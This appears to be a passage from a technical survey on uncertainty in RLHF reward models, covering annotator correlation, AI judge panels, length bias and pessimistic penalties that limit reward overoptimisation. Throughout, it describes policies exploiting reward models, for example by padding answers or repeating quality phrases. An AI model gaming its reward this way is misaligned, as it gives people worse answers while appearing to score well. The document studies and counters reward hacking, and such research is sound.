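Posterior networks, which Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, combine density with evidential outputs. They address a weakness of evidential networks, whose outputs can take any value on unfamiliar inputs. A posterior network fits a density to the embeddings $\phi(x)$ of each class and calculates the evidence for class $y$ as

$$\alpha_y = \alpha_0 + N_y\, p(\phi(x) \mid y)$$

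where $N_y$ is the number of training cases in the class. Far from the data, the density falls to zero and only the prior remains, which is the right behaviour.

The product depends on the scale of the embedding, though, because a density is a probability per unit of volume, so it is not really a number of cases. Doubling every number in a ten-number embedding divides the density by 1,024 without changing any data. Getting a count would require choosing how large a region around the input to treat as similar.

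Shen, Ryu and colleagues found in their experiments that density gave no clear advantage over direct evidential outputs and could work poorly even with a moderate number of dimensions, whereas a reward model's embedding has thousands. Their theorem about fixed targets also covers the loss that posterior networks use, so training still pushes the concentration on familiar inputs towards a preset level. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) gives density methods some credit for ranking predictions coherently but notes that their uncertainty lacks a firm theoretical basis.

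### Common text can lack relevant comparisons

The probability a language model assigns to a text is a density that is easy to compute, but it is an unreliable measure of support for a reward model. It mostly reflects the language model's pretraining text, and annotators may have judged none of that text. It also depends on length, since adding a sentence always makes a text less probable. Averaging over words removes this effect but favours repetition. The overoptimised answer that repeated phrases about quality would be easy to predict after the first few phrases, even if no annotator ever saw anything like it.

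Fitting the density to the annotators' responses solves the first problem, but the density still doesn't measure how the two answers in a pair differ. Suppose annotators judged 10,000 pairs of legal answers, and both answers in each pair always had the same amount of legal detail. The density of legal text would be high, but the evenly matched count for extra legal detail would be zero, because features that both answers share cancel in the comparison.

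A developer could instead fit the density to the differences between paired embeddings. This density would correctly show no support for extra legal detail. It would also show plenty of support for the untested response D in Zhu and colleagues' four-response example, because many compared pairs differed in the same way.

Density of differences still ignores how a model combines evidence. In the original legal example, annotators tested friendliness and legal detail separately, and no pair differed in both. A pair in which one response has one more unit of each would have almost no density, but the linear model adds the two effects and gives it a count of 3.0. If friendliness matters less in a legal answer than in a casual one, the effects don't add up, and the low density is a better warning than the count. When a pair has a high count but a low density of differences, its support comes mainly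 from the model's assumptions, so it is a good pair to send to annotators.

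## Correlated errors and systematic errors

Collecting more labels raises a count only if the new labels add information. The formulas so far treat labels as independent, but they often aren't. Researchers use "correlated errors" for several problems, and each affects the count differently. Labels from the same annotator are worth a smaller number of independent labels, and a developer can correct for this. When many responses depend on the same feature and few labels test it, their scores tend to be wrong together, which a list of individual counts doesn't show. If all the labels share a bias, the score can be wrong even when the count is high.

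### Labels that share an annotator

Suppose annotators compare evenly matched pairs in which one response is a unit friendlier than the other. Some people like friendliness more than others, so someone who picked the friendlier response last time is slightly more likely to pick it again. Let $s^2$ be the variance of one label and $\rho$ the correlation between two labels from the same person. The average of $m$ labels from that person has variance

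$$\frac{1}{m^2}\big[m s^2 + m(m-1)\rho s^2\big] = \frac{s^2}{m}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

Independent labels would give $s^2/m$. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which comes from survey sampling. If $n$ labels come in groups of $m$, the number of independent labels they are worth is

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.05$, the value of 1,000 labels depends heavily on how many people supplied them:

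| Annotators | Labels from each | Independent labels they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 19.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 168 |
| 100 | 10 | 690 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Even with a correlation of only $\rho = 0.05$ between one person's labels, those labels never count for more than $1/\rho = 20$ independent labels, however many the person supplies. Extra labels from the same person help determine that person's taste, so learning more about what people in general prefer requires more people. If the reward model is meant to serve only that one person, all 1,000 labels count. A correlation of 0.05 arises when annotators' chances of picking the friendlier response vary with a standard deviation of only 11 percentage points.

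Differences in care also cause correlation. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, model chatbot users who choose between two responses. If a fraction $p$ of people would prefer the first response, user $j$ picks it with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \eta_j\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$$

where the attentiveness $\eta_j$ is 0 for someone who clicks at random and 1 for someone who chooses carefully. Suppose half the users click at random and the other half pick the friendlier response 75% of the time. Two labels from the same user then have a correlation of 0.067, so one user's labels are worth at most 15.

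The correlation matters only where the labels test the same feature. A person's strong views on friendliness add no uncertainty about legal detail. Likewise, if someone tends to click the response on the left, showing the responses in random order stops this habit from favouring any feature.

### How correlated human labels are

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators. They illustrate the effect it could have using an example of 1,000 raters who supply one label each and work in groups of 200 under shared conditions. At an assumed correlation of 0.1 within groups, the 1,000 labels are worth about 48 independent labels.

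Some recent studies come close to measuring how correlated labels are. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people chose between stories written by language models, and a statistical model separated the effect of the annotator from the effect of the story pair. The annotator had the larger effect in 12 of 18 analyses. For overall preference, the correlation between labels on the same pair was only 0.03. Resampling story pairs to estimate uncertainty did not account for the same annotators labeling multiple pairs, so results reached significance too easily.

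In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emojis that language models had chosen, and the rater's identity explained 29% of the random variation. Much of this would cancel when the same rater scores both responses in a comparison, since a strict rater marks both down. But leaving out either of two of the three raters changed which model ranked first, so differences in taste may have mattered too.

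The $\rho$ in the design effect is the correlation that remains between labels after subtracting the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities from them. Ordinary agreement statistics are easier to find, but they don't make this subtraction. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 comparisons. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.43. Using 0.43 as $\rho$ would be a mistake, because experts often agree because one response is better, and the fitted probabilities already account for that.

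The study's small pool of 16 experts is more worrying. They supplied 16,953 labels, or about 1,060 each. If a correlation of just 0.05 remained within each expert's labels about some feature, the full set would provide only as much information about that feature as about 310 independent labels.

### Panels of AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models as annotators, sometimes in panels that vote. Researchers have measured correlation among these model judges much more thoroughly, because they can run every judge on the same questions and check the answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the design effect to the judges' errors, and *SynthAVE* (2026) does the same for labels in online retail. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) focuses on preference pairs.

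| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Independent judges they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, language inference questions | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, preference pairs | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE*, retail labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

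When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed on an inference question, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong roughly 0.02% of the time. Ten human labels per question were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, though Kohli estimated this by drawing labels from each question's overall distribution instead of tracking each person's labels.

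Using models from different companies doesn't reliably make errors less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, and that accurate models do too. Among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was about the same between companies (0.42) as within one (0.40). Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six frontier judges raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges, and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, with an effective size of 1.4, was right on 93.3% of the same pairs. A few accurate labels can be more useful than many less accurate ones, and an effective sample size doesn't reflect this unless it also accounts for the accuracy of each label.

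These panel figures describe several judges labelling the same pair. Reward model data often has one label per pair, and if a single AI judge supplies all of them, the entire dataset is one group. A correlation of 0.05 would then reduce the effective sample size of 100,000 comparisons to about 20. Dividing the pairs among several judges helps only with the errors they don't share. When judges agree, *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, therefore considers both that the label is correct and that the judges share a bias, and updates the probability of each explanation as new judgments arrive.

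### A covariance that allows for groups

The design effect assumes equal groups and one correlation. A more general correction changes the sandwich estimator from the section on curvature so that it adds up errors within each group before squaring them. Let $e_i$ be label $i$ minus its fitted probability, and let $g$ index the groups:

$$\mathbf{u}_g = \sum_{i \in g} e_i d_i, \qquad J = \sum_g \mathbf{u}_g \mathbf{u}_g^\top, \qquad v_{\text{group}} = d^\top H^{-1} J H^{-1} d$$

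If the errors within a group are independent, they mostly cancel in $\mathbf{u}_g$, and $J$ is close to $H$. If an annotator keeps erring in favour of friendliness, the errors accumulate, $J$ grows in that direction, and the count $4/v_{\text{group}}$ falls, without anyone having to estimate $\rho$. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, uses this formula in a Bradley–Terry model and groups results by the pair of conversations, because many judges can get the same ambiguous pair wrong. For a reward model, the groups could be annotators, prompts, or sets of near-duplicate responses.

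The formula fails when there are few groups. Without a penalty, fitting the model makes the $\mathbf{u}_g$ sum to exactly zero. If one person supplied every label, the only $\mathbf{u}_g$ must be zero, which gives every prediction zero variance and an infinite count. With 16 annotators, $J$ covers at most 15 directions of an embedding that may have 4,096, so some predictions will have infinite counts, and a policy that searches for high counts could find them. Even for a prediction chosen in advance, a variance estimated from 16 groups has a relative error of roughly 37%, the same as with an ensemble of 16.

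With few groups, it is safer to average the ratio of $v_{\text{group}}$ to the ordinary variance over many well-covered differences, then divide all the counts by that average. Retraining can also account for groups if each refit resamples whole annotators. The parametric bootstrap, which was the more accurate version of retraining for Thomassen and colleagues' medical models, simulates every label independently, so it misses the correlation between labels from the same annotator.

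All of these corrections require knowing who supplied each label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets don't reliably include this information. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French website where people vote on chatbot answers, acknowledges that its resampling of individual votes can't account for users who voted more than once.

### Modelling how annotators differ

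Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, put differences between annotators into the reward model itself. They multiply the reward difference by a reliability $a(x)$ that depends on the annotator's traits $x$, such as age, education and familiarity with language models:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(a(x)\,[r(y_1) - r(y_2)]\big)$$

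A reliability of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, 0 gives a coin flip, and a negative value describes someone who tends to pick the worse response. The information in a label on an evenly matched pair is proportional to $a(x)^2$, as with attention in Xing's model.

Nobody knows the reliabilities in advance, so the method learns them together with the reward weights, alternating between the two. This costs some information. Let $I_{ww}$ be the average information per label about the reward weights, $I_{aa}$ the information about the reliabilities, and $I_{wa}$ and its transpose $I_{aw}$ the overlap between them. The variance of a predicted reward difference is then

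$$v = \frac{1}{n}\, d^\top \big(I_{ww} - I_{wa} I_{aa}^{-1} I_{aw}\big)^{-1} d$$

The subtracted term is the information lost because a strong preference could come from either a large reward difference or a reliable annotator. Leaving it out would make the counts too high. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a linear reward on fixed embeddings, intervals based on this variance become accurate as the data grow. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, their 95% intervals for rewards contained the true value 92% to 95% of the time.

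They also applied the method to PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, from which they took 42,306 comparisons. Annotators who were somewhat familiar with language models had higher estimated reliability than the baseline group, and those unsure whether they had used one had lower estimated reliability. In best-of-N sampling with the fitted rewards, choosing responses by the lower end of the interval instead of the estimate gave a higher score from a separate gold model in 17 of 20 tests. The gains were small. With 128 candidates, for example, the score rose from 244 to 250.

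The method still treats the 42,306 comparisons as independent, although each person supplied about 28 on average and comparisons built from one person's scores for the same prompt can share a response. It also assigns the same reliability to people with the same recorded traits, so their individual tastes remain in the errors. The interval for the extra reliability of people aged 45 to 54 runs from 0.247 to 0.257, which is very precise for a trait measured on 1,500 people. If the leftover correlation between one person's errors were 0.05, the design effect would be 2.4 and such intervals should be about 1.5 times as wide.

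### Responses that are wrong together

Independent labels can still produce predictions with shared errors, because the same fitted weights score every response. For two reward differences $d_a$ and $d_b$, the covariance of their errors is

$$c_{ab} = d_a^\top H^{-1} d_b$$

and the variance of the gap between them is $v_a + v_b - 2c_{ab}$.

Liu and colleagues leave out the covariance when they test whether one response has a higher reward than another. They argue that the responses are independent because they come from different language models. But the uncertainty comes from the reward weights, which are the same for both responses. In the legal example, suppose one response has three more units of legal detail than the reference and another has two more. Adding their variances gives 16.5, but the correct variance for the difference between them is 1.27. If one response instead has one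 unit more than the reference and the other has one unit less, adding the variances gives 2.5, but the correct value is 5.1. For responses that aren't independent, Liu and colleagues offer an upper bound that adds the two standard errors. This bound has the same drawback as those in *RewardUQ*.

The covariance matters even more for a whole policy. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses, each with one more unit of legal detail than its reference. Each reward difference has a standard error of 1.13 and an evenly matched count of 3.1. The average of the 1,000 differences also has a standard error of 1.13, because all the predictions use the same poorly estimated weight and so share the same error. If the errors were independent, averaging would reduce the standard error to 0.04.

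Suppose instead that each of the 1,000 responses relies on a different feature, and each feature has its own four comparisons. Every count is still 3.1, but the errors are now independent, so the standard error of the average really is 0.04. The two policies have identical lists of counts, yet the estimate of average reward is about thirty times as uncertain for the first policy as for the second.

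The variance of the average depends only on the average difference from the references, $\bar d$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \bar d^\top H^{-1} \bar d$$

A developer can therefore report one count for the policy's average reward alongside the counts for individual responses. With retrained models, the equivalent is to average the rewards within each refit and measure how much the averages vary across refits. AdvPO takes its worst case over all responses jointly, so it also accounts for these shared errors.

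It would also help to know which feature the responses share. If $q_k$ are the perpendicular directions that diagonalise $H$ and $h_k$ is the information in each, then

$$\bar d^\top H^{-1}\bar d = \sum_k \frac{(q_k^\top \bar d)^2}{h_k}$$

and the largest terms identify the directions behind the uncertainty. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, show that similar directions can have a recognisable meaning. They found the main directions of variation in the embedding differences from 550,000 comparisons. One direction alone predicted which response was more humorous and entertaining 96% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary reward model using the same embeddings. But they tested the 100 directions with the most variation, and a poorly supported feature lies among those with the least. A developer might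 have to read the responses that go furthest in such a direction to work out what it represents.

### A confident preference for longer answers

Reward models often learn to favour length (Duan, Rong and colleagues, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, 2026). A made-up example shows how the count behaves when this happens. Annotators compare pairs of equally good answers in which one is 100 words longer, and they pick the longer one 60% of the time because it looks more thorough. The extra words are padding, so their true value is zero, but the fitted weight is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ per 100 words. The table assumes that the longer answer wins exactly 60% of comparisons in each dataset.

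| Comparisons | Fitted weight | 95% interval | Evenly matched comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.41 | −0.23 to 1.04 | 38 |
| 400 | 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.61 | 384 |
| 4,000 | 0.41 | 0.34 to 0.47 | 3,840 |
| 40,000 | 0.41 | 0.39 to 0.43 | 38,400 |

With 40 comparisons, the interval includes the true value of zero. More data narrows the interval around the wrong value. With 4,000 comparisons, an answer padded with 500 extra words gets a reward 2.0 higher than its reference. This score is wrong even though the reward model has low uncertainty and the count of 154 reflects real data support.

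The mean squared error of an estimate is its variance plus its squared bias. Here the squared bias is 0.164, so even with unlimited labels, the estimate is only as accurate as one from $4/0.164 \approx 24$ unbiased, evenly matched comparisons. This is close to the limit of 20 for labels from a single person, and the reason is similar, because a bias shared by every annotator acts like a correlation within one group that contains all the labels. The bias can't be detected from the data because there is no second group to compare with.

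This limit applies to every method of estimating variance. Let $w$ be the true reward weights and $b$ the annotators' shared bias, so that the probability of a label is

$$\sigma\big((w+b)^\top d\big)$$

The labels depend only on the sum $w+b$, so people who truly value length and people fooled by length produce the same data. Retraining doesn't help, because every refit learns from the same biased labels. The ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues tested shared faults of this kind.

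Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show how a small shared shift could grow during training. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from annotators under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the more comforting of two equally good responses. The overall preference moves from 50% to 53%, regardless of how correlated the annotators are, and the reward difference rises by 0.12. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the comforting response over the other by 3.3. They present this as a hypothesis to test and have no direct evidence that strain affects RLHF labels.

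There is better evidence that two reliable panels can have different preferences. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) studied 1,600 summaries that both three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. Each panel's average rating was reliable, so a correction for annotator noise would not have ruled out either panel. Yet an AI judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the AI judge's scores did. Two reward models, each trained on one such panel's ratings, could both have high effective sample sizes and still rank the same summaries differently.

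A reward model with the wrong form can also make systematic errors even when the labels are accurate. Suppose longer answers are better for how-to questions, which make up most of the data, but worse for questions with a one-word answer. A linear reward model with a single weight for length will favor longer answers to both. The effective sample size will also be equally high for both, because the model treats evidence from one as applying to the other. The grouped sandwich estimator doesn't fix this, because it also measures only variance.

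### What a coverage measure can leave to other checks

A measure of coverage arguably doesn't have to detect every fault. A low count still shows that a score rests on little evidence, whatever biases the labels have. This defence works as long as developers respond to a high count by checking for other problems. It is weaker if they use the count as a general measure of trust, because a penalty on low counts would then favour a bias towards long answers that many labels support over a real improvement that few labels cover.

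The most direct check for length bias is to pad some answers without adding content and have careful annotators compare the padded and original versions. In the example, if these annotators are indifferent to padding, about 200 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting that the learned weight is too high, an error that could not be detected with another 40,000 ordinary labels.

A developer can also add the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry model as a separate predictor. *What Wins a Vote?* does this for several features of presentation and warns against reading the remaining preference as pure skill. Longer answers may contain more useful material, so removing the whole effect of length can remove some real quality. The model by Duan and colleagues uses only a few reward factors for each response, which is meant to drop misleading features automatically. They report less overoptimisation,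 but favouring fewer factors is unlikely to remove length if it reliably predicts the labels.

Other faults need different evidence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends fact-checking and expert labels when annotators may prefer fluent but false answers, and repeated calibration tasks when their standards may drift. For AI judges, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that more labels from one design reduce its random error, but errors due to the choice of model or scoring method shrink only when researchers average over several designs.

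Counts can help decide where to direct this effort. If a policy is moving towards responses with low counts, ordinary labels on those responses are the most useful to collect. If it is moving quickly in a direction with a high count, as it would with padding, a few expert labels will probably reveal more than thousands more from the same annotators.

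## Using effective sample size to limit optimisation

When a policy drifts towards responses that few comparisons support, a developer can lower their rewards, refuse to reward them, ask a better judge, or collect comparisons that cover them. Each of these options can use $n$, the number of evenly matched comparisons supporting the estimated reward difference between a response and its reference, after any reduction for correlated labels. The estimated difference has a variance of $4/n$ and a standard error of $2/\sqrt n$.

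### A penalty set by the KL weight

Coste and colleagues and Yang and colleagues had to tune the strength of their uncertainty penalties. Hahami and colleagues derive a strength from the KL penalty that policy training already uses. They replace the single reward with a distribution $p$ of plausible rewards, and imagine an adversary who can swap $p$ for a worse distribution $Q$ but pays $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The pessimistic reward is what remains after the adversary's best move:

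$$\tilde r = \min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the adversary does best by shifting it down by $\sigma^2/\beta$, which costs $\sigma^2/2\beta$. Substituting $\sigma^2 = 4/n$ gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} = \mu - \frac{2}{\beta n}$$

When $\beta = 0.1$, a response that scores 2.0 with a count of 400 loses 0.05, which leaves 1.95. A response that scores 3.0 with a count of 10 loses 2.0, which leaves 1.0, so it now ranks below the first.

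A smaller $\beta$ makes the penalty larger because the policy then reacts more strongly to rewards. At $\beta = 0.1$, an extra reward of 1.0 makes a response about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others, so a small error in the reward greatly distorts the policy.

The formula holds only when errors are normally distributed. Suppose eight members of an ensemble score a response 3 and two score it 0. The mean is 2.4 and the variance 1.6, so the formula gives −5.6, far below any member's score. The exact expression gives 0.16. Hahami and colleagues warn that the formula's result can be too low in this way when $\beta$ is small, but still recommend it for small ensembles because they can't estimate the finer shape of a distribution.

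The variance also has to be the right size. A tuned penalty can compensate for a variance that is four times too small, but this one can't. If the response with a true count of 10 had a reported count of 40, its score after the penalty would be 2.5 and it would win. Both $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ must also describe a difference from a reference response, although Hahami and colleagues write them for a single response.

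Even then, the strength of the penalty isn't fully determined, because the $\beta$ that limits the policy and the $\beta$ that limits the adversary serve different purposes, and the paper sets them equal for simplicity. The direction of the adjustment is also a choice. A developer who wants protection against the reward model's errors would apply the penalty, while one who only wants the highest expected reward would use $\mu$ unchanged. Another derivation in the same paper gives a bonus for uncertainty, $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$.

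### Penalties in $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n$

A penalty based on confidence intervals would instead be a fixed number of standard errors, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method uses a penalty of this form.

| Count | Standard error | Penalty of two standard errors | Penalty of $2/\beta n$ at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 2.0 |
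| 25 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The $1/n$ penalty is larger below a count of 25 and smaller above it. A penalty of two standard errors would also rank the well-supported response higher in the example, but only narrowly (1.80 to 1.74).

The two penalties differ more in how far they let a policy optimise. In the legal example, each unit of legal detail adds an estimated 1 to the reward. With four comparisons, that estimate has a standard error of 1.13, so after subtracting two standard errors, every added unit lowers the penalised reward. With 400 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.11, and each unit adds 0.77 after the penalty, however many units the response already has. Only the KL penalty then limits how much legal detail the policy adds.

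The $1/n$ penalty grows with the square of the distance, so it always sets a stopping point. With four comparisons, the best amount is 0.08 units more than the reference, and with 400 it is 7.9 units more. This seems a better way to limit an optimiser, because a linear model predicts that the hundredth unit is as good as the first, and that prediction deserves little trust. The difference matters less in best-of-N sampling, where the candidates are already fixed, which fits Yang and colleagues' results.

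### The optimiser chooses its own errors

A 95% interval contains the true reward 95% of the time if someone picks the response without looking at the scores. But an optimiser picks the response with the highest score, which tends to be one the reward model overrates.

Suppose $N$ candidates are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The largest error grows roughly as

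$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

For 1,000 candidates, the formula gives 3.7 standard errors, somewhat above the true average of 3.2. The winner's score is therefore almost certain to lie above the usual interval, which extends only 1.96 standard errors. The average overestimate is 0.65 with an effective sample size of 100 and 2.05 with one of 10.

A developer can widen the confidence interval to account for selecting a response from many candidates. For 95% confidence that a response beats its reference, its score must exceed the reference's by 1.645 standard errors if the response wasn't selected, but by 3.9 if it was selected from 1,000 candidates. Because the standard error is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the same margin then requires 5.6 times the effective sample size.

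Reinforcement learning has no fixed number of candidates, so the corresponding bound replaces $\ln N$ with the KL divergence from the starting model. A policy at a KL divergence of 10 could gain up to 4.5 standard errors of reward from error alone. In practice, candidates share errors, which makes the search less damaging. However, for a linear reward model with 4,096 features, an interval meant to hold for every possible response at once would extend about 65 standard errors in each direction. A penalty that large would block almost everything, so the useful strength lies somewhere between 2 and 65 standard errors and depends on how hard the optimiser searches.

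Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, prove that a penalty can overcome the problem in a simplified linear setting. Under fairly strong assumptions, their pessimistic rule beats ordinary best-of-N by a margin that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log N}$. The rule's shortfall from the best candidate becomes negligible relative to that candidate's reward.

In the experiments, a small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a reward model chose one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. With an uncertainty penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was 81.1% with 512 answers.

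The penalty uses a second network that learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's prediction error indicates how unusual an answer is. This error can't be converted to a count, because its size depends on the network used. A larger network predicted the features more accurately (an average error of 0.127 instead of 0.242) but made a slightly worse penalty. The typical answers also came from the language model, not from the reward model's training comparisons, so the penalty measures how unusual an answer is for the policy.

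On the unrelated tasks of BigBench-Hard, the reward model's accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, and the penalty raised the final accuracy to 11.0%. Choosing the least unusual answer without using the reward model gave 22.1%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's misleading preferences on unfamiliar problems. Part of the penalty's benefit may also come from formatting. In one of their examples, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer without the requested format from 1st to 996th out of 1,000.

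### One worst case for the whole policy

All these penalties treat each response separately, as if the reward model could be wrong about each in the most damaging way at the same time. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, instead look for the single set of last-layer weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. Their method is AdvPO. With $g$ for the difference between the average embeddings of the policy's responses and of the reference responses, its penalty is

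$$b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i \sum_{y \in \{y_c,\,y_r\}} \phi(x_i,y)\,\phi(x_i,y)^\top$$

where $b$ is the radius of the region of plausible weights. This is close to Zhu and colleagues' theory, put into a practical training method.

Because one set of weights must apply to every response, the joint penalty can't exceed the average of the separate penalties. The two are equal if every response adds the same feature, and the joint penalty is much smaller if each adds a different one. In effect, AdvPO penalises a response according to how much its error overlaps with the policy's average error, so a response that moves against the policy's drift can get a bonus.

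However, the matrix $M$ is faulty because it sums over individual responses instead of differences. Suppose the 100 friendliness pairs in the legal example were all legal answers, with one unit of legal detail in both responses. Without the ridge term, one unit of legal detail would have a leverage of 0.0096, which corresponds to 104 cases in linear regression, even though only four comparisons tested legal detail. AdvPO also leaves out the weights $p(1-p)$, as *RewardUQ*'s linear head does. Summing over embedding differences with those weights would fix both problems and give the matrix $H$ needed for a count.

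Despite this fault, the uncertainty was a useful warning. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model and policy, it rose as the learned reward diverged from the gold reward. Ordinary training overoptimised on both datasets, while AdvPO kept the gold reward high.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies. Both GPT-4 and human annotators judged the responses, because GPT-4's judgements alone depended too much on the order of the responses. The remaining comparisons in each row were ties.

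| AdvPO's opponent | Dialogue: wins and losses | Summaries: wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31% to 20% | 75% to 18% |
| Ordinary training with reference responses | 35.5% to 25% | 55% to 39% |
| Same uncertainty, penalised per response | 36% to 24.5% | 67% to 30% |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, penalised per response | 43% to 30.5% | 77% to 20% |
| Ensemble of low-rank adapters | 65.5% to 19% | 84% to 16% |
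| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% to 30.5% | 74% to 17% |

Reference responses seem to explain much of AdvPO's gain on summaries. Its lead shrinks from 57 points to 16 when ordinary training also uses references, and AdvPO does badly without them. The version that penalised each response apparently had no references, so AdvPO's win over it doesn't isolate the benefit of a joint worst case.

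The equivalent rule for counts would use the single count for the policy's average reward, which says little about individual answers.

### Distances and shrinkage

A count can also come from a distance. The Mahalanobis distance $D$ measures how far an input lies from the average, relative to how much the data vary in that direction. In a linear regression with an intercept and $m$ training cases, the leverage is

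$$h = \frac1m + \frac{D^2}{m-1}$$

With 10,000 cases, an input at a distance of 10 therefore has an effective sample size of 99.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward. They first train the reward model to compress each response into a small set of features that keeps only what helps predict preferences. In that space, responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model lay far from the starting model's answers. In an ordinary reward model's features, outliers did not reliably indicate exploitation. If that finding holds generally, an effective sample size computed from ordinary embeddings could give false alarms and miss real failures.

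They trained policies from four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used GPT-4 as the judge. On helpfulness prompts, the distance penalty won 51–62% of comparisons against a KL penalty on the same reward model and lost 13–17%. On harmlessness prompts, it won 30–33% and lost 24–28%. With Llama 2, it also beat the same reward model with no penalty, by 28% to 24% on helpfulness and by 39% to 16% on harmlessness, where there was more exploitation left to fix.

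These distances are measured from the starting model's answers, so the penalty resembles a KL penalty that limits only changes in the features that affect preferences, not changes in wording. Like a KL penalty, it does not depend on what annotators judged. Replacing the reference data with embedding differences from the comparisons would bring it closer to a count.

Another approach shrinks uncertain rewards instead of subtracting from them. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply it to GRPO, a common training algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and rescales each reward by the group's mean and standard deviation. In their example, a padded answer scores 20 and a good, brief one scores 8. The padded answer pulls the group's mean up to 9, so training discourages the good answer. Their method, UARM, multiplies each response's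 distance from the mean by a reliability weight. If $s^2$ is the variance of true rewards within the group and the noise variance is $4/n$, the weight is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + 4/n} = \frac{n}{n + 4/s^2}$$

With $s = 1$ and a group mean of 0, the response that scored 2.0 with a count of 400 shrinks to 1.98, and the one that scored 3.0 with a count of 10 shrinks to 2.14. The less certain response still ranks higher, which it did not under the $1/n$ penalty. If true rewards are normally distributed with this mean and variance, shrinkage gives each response's expected true reward. That expectation stays correct however many candidates the optimiser searches, so a developer needs no extra correction for selection. However, the spread of true rewards is hard to know, especially for unusual responses.

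UARM, however, derives its noise variance from an interval meant to contain 90% of the ratings for similar responses, rather than from a count. That interval stays wide if annotators disagree, even with unlimited data, so its width reflects both disagreement and a shortage of evidence. The printed formula also divides the interval's full width by the normal quantile when it should divide half the width, which makes the noise variance four times too large.

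Pan and colleagues tested how well their reward model predicted ratings on the half of the test set where it was most certain. It explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variation on three datasets, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best alternative on each. They claim in the abstract that their method leads to less reward hacking and better policies, but their experiments include no policy training. The guarantee for the intervals also requires new responses to come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and policy optimisation changes that distribution.

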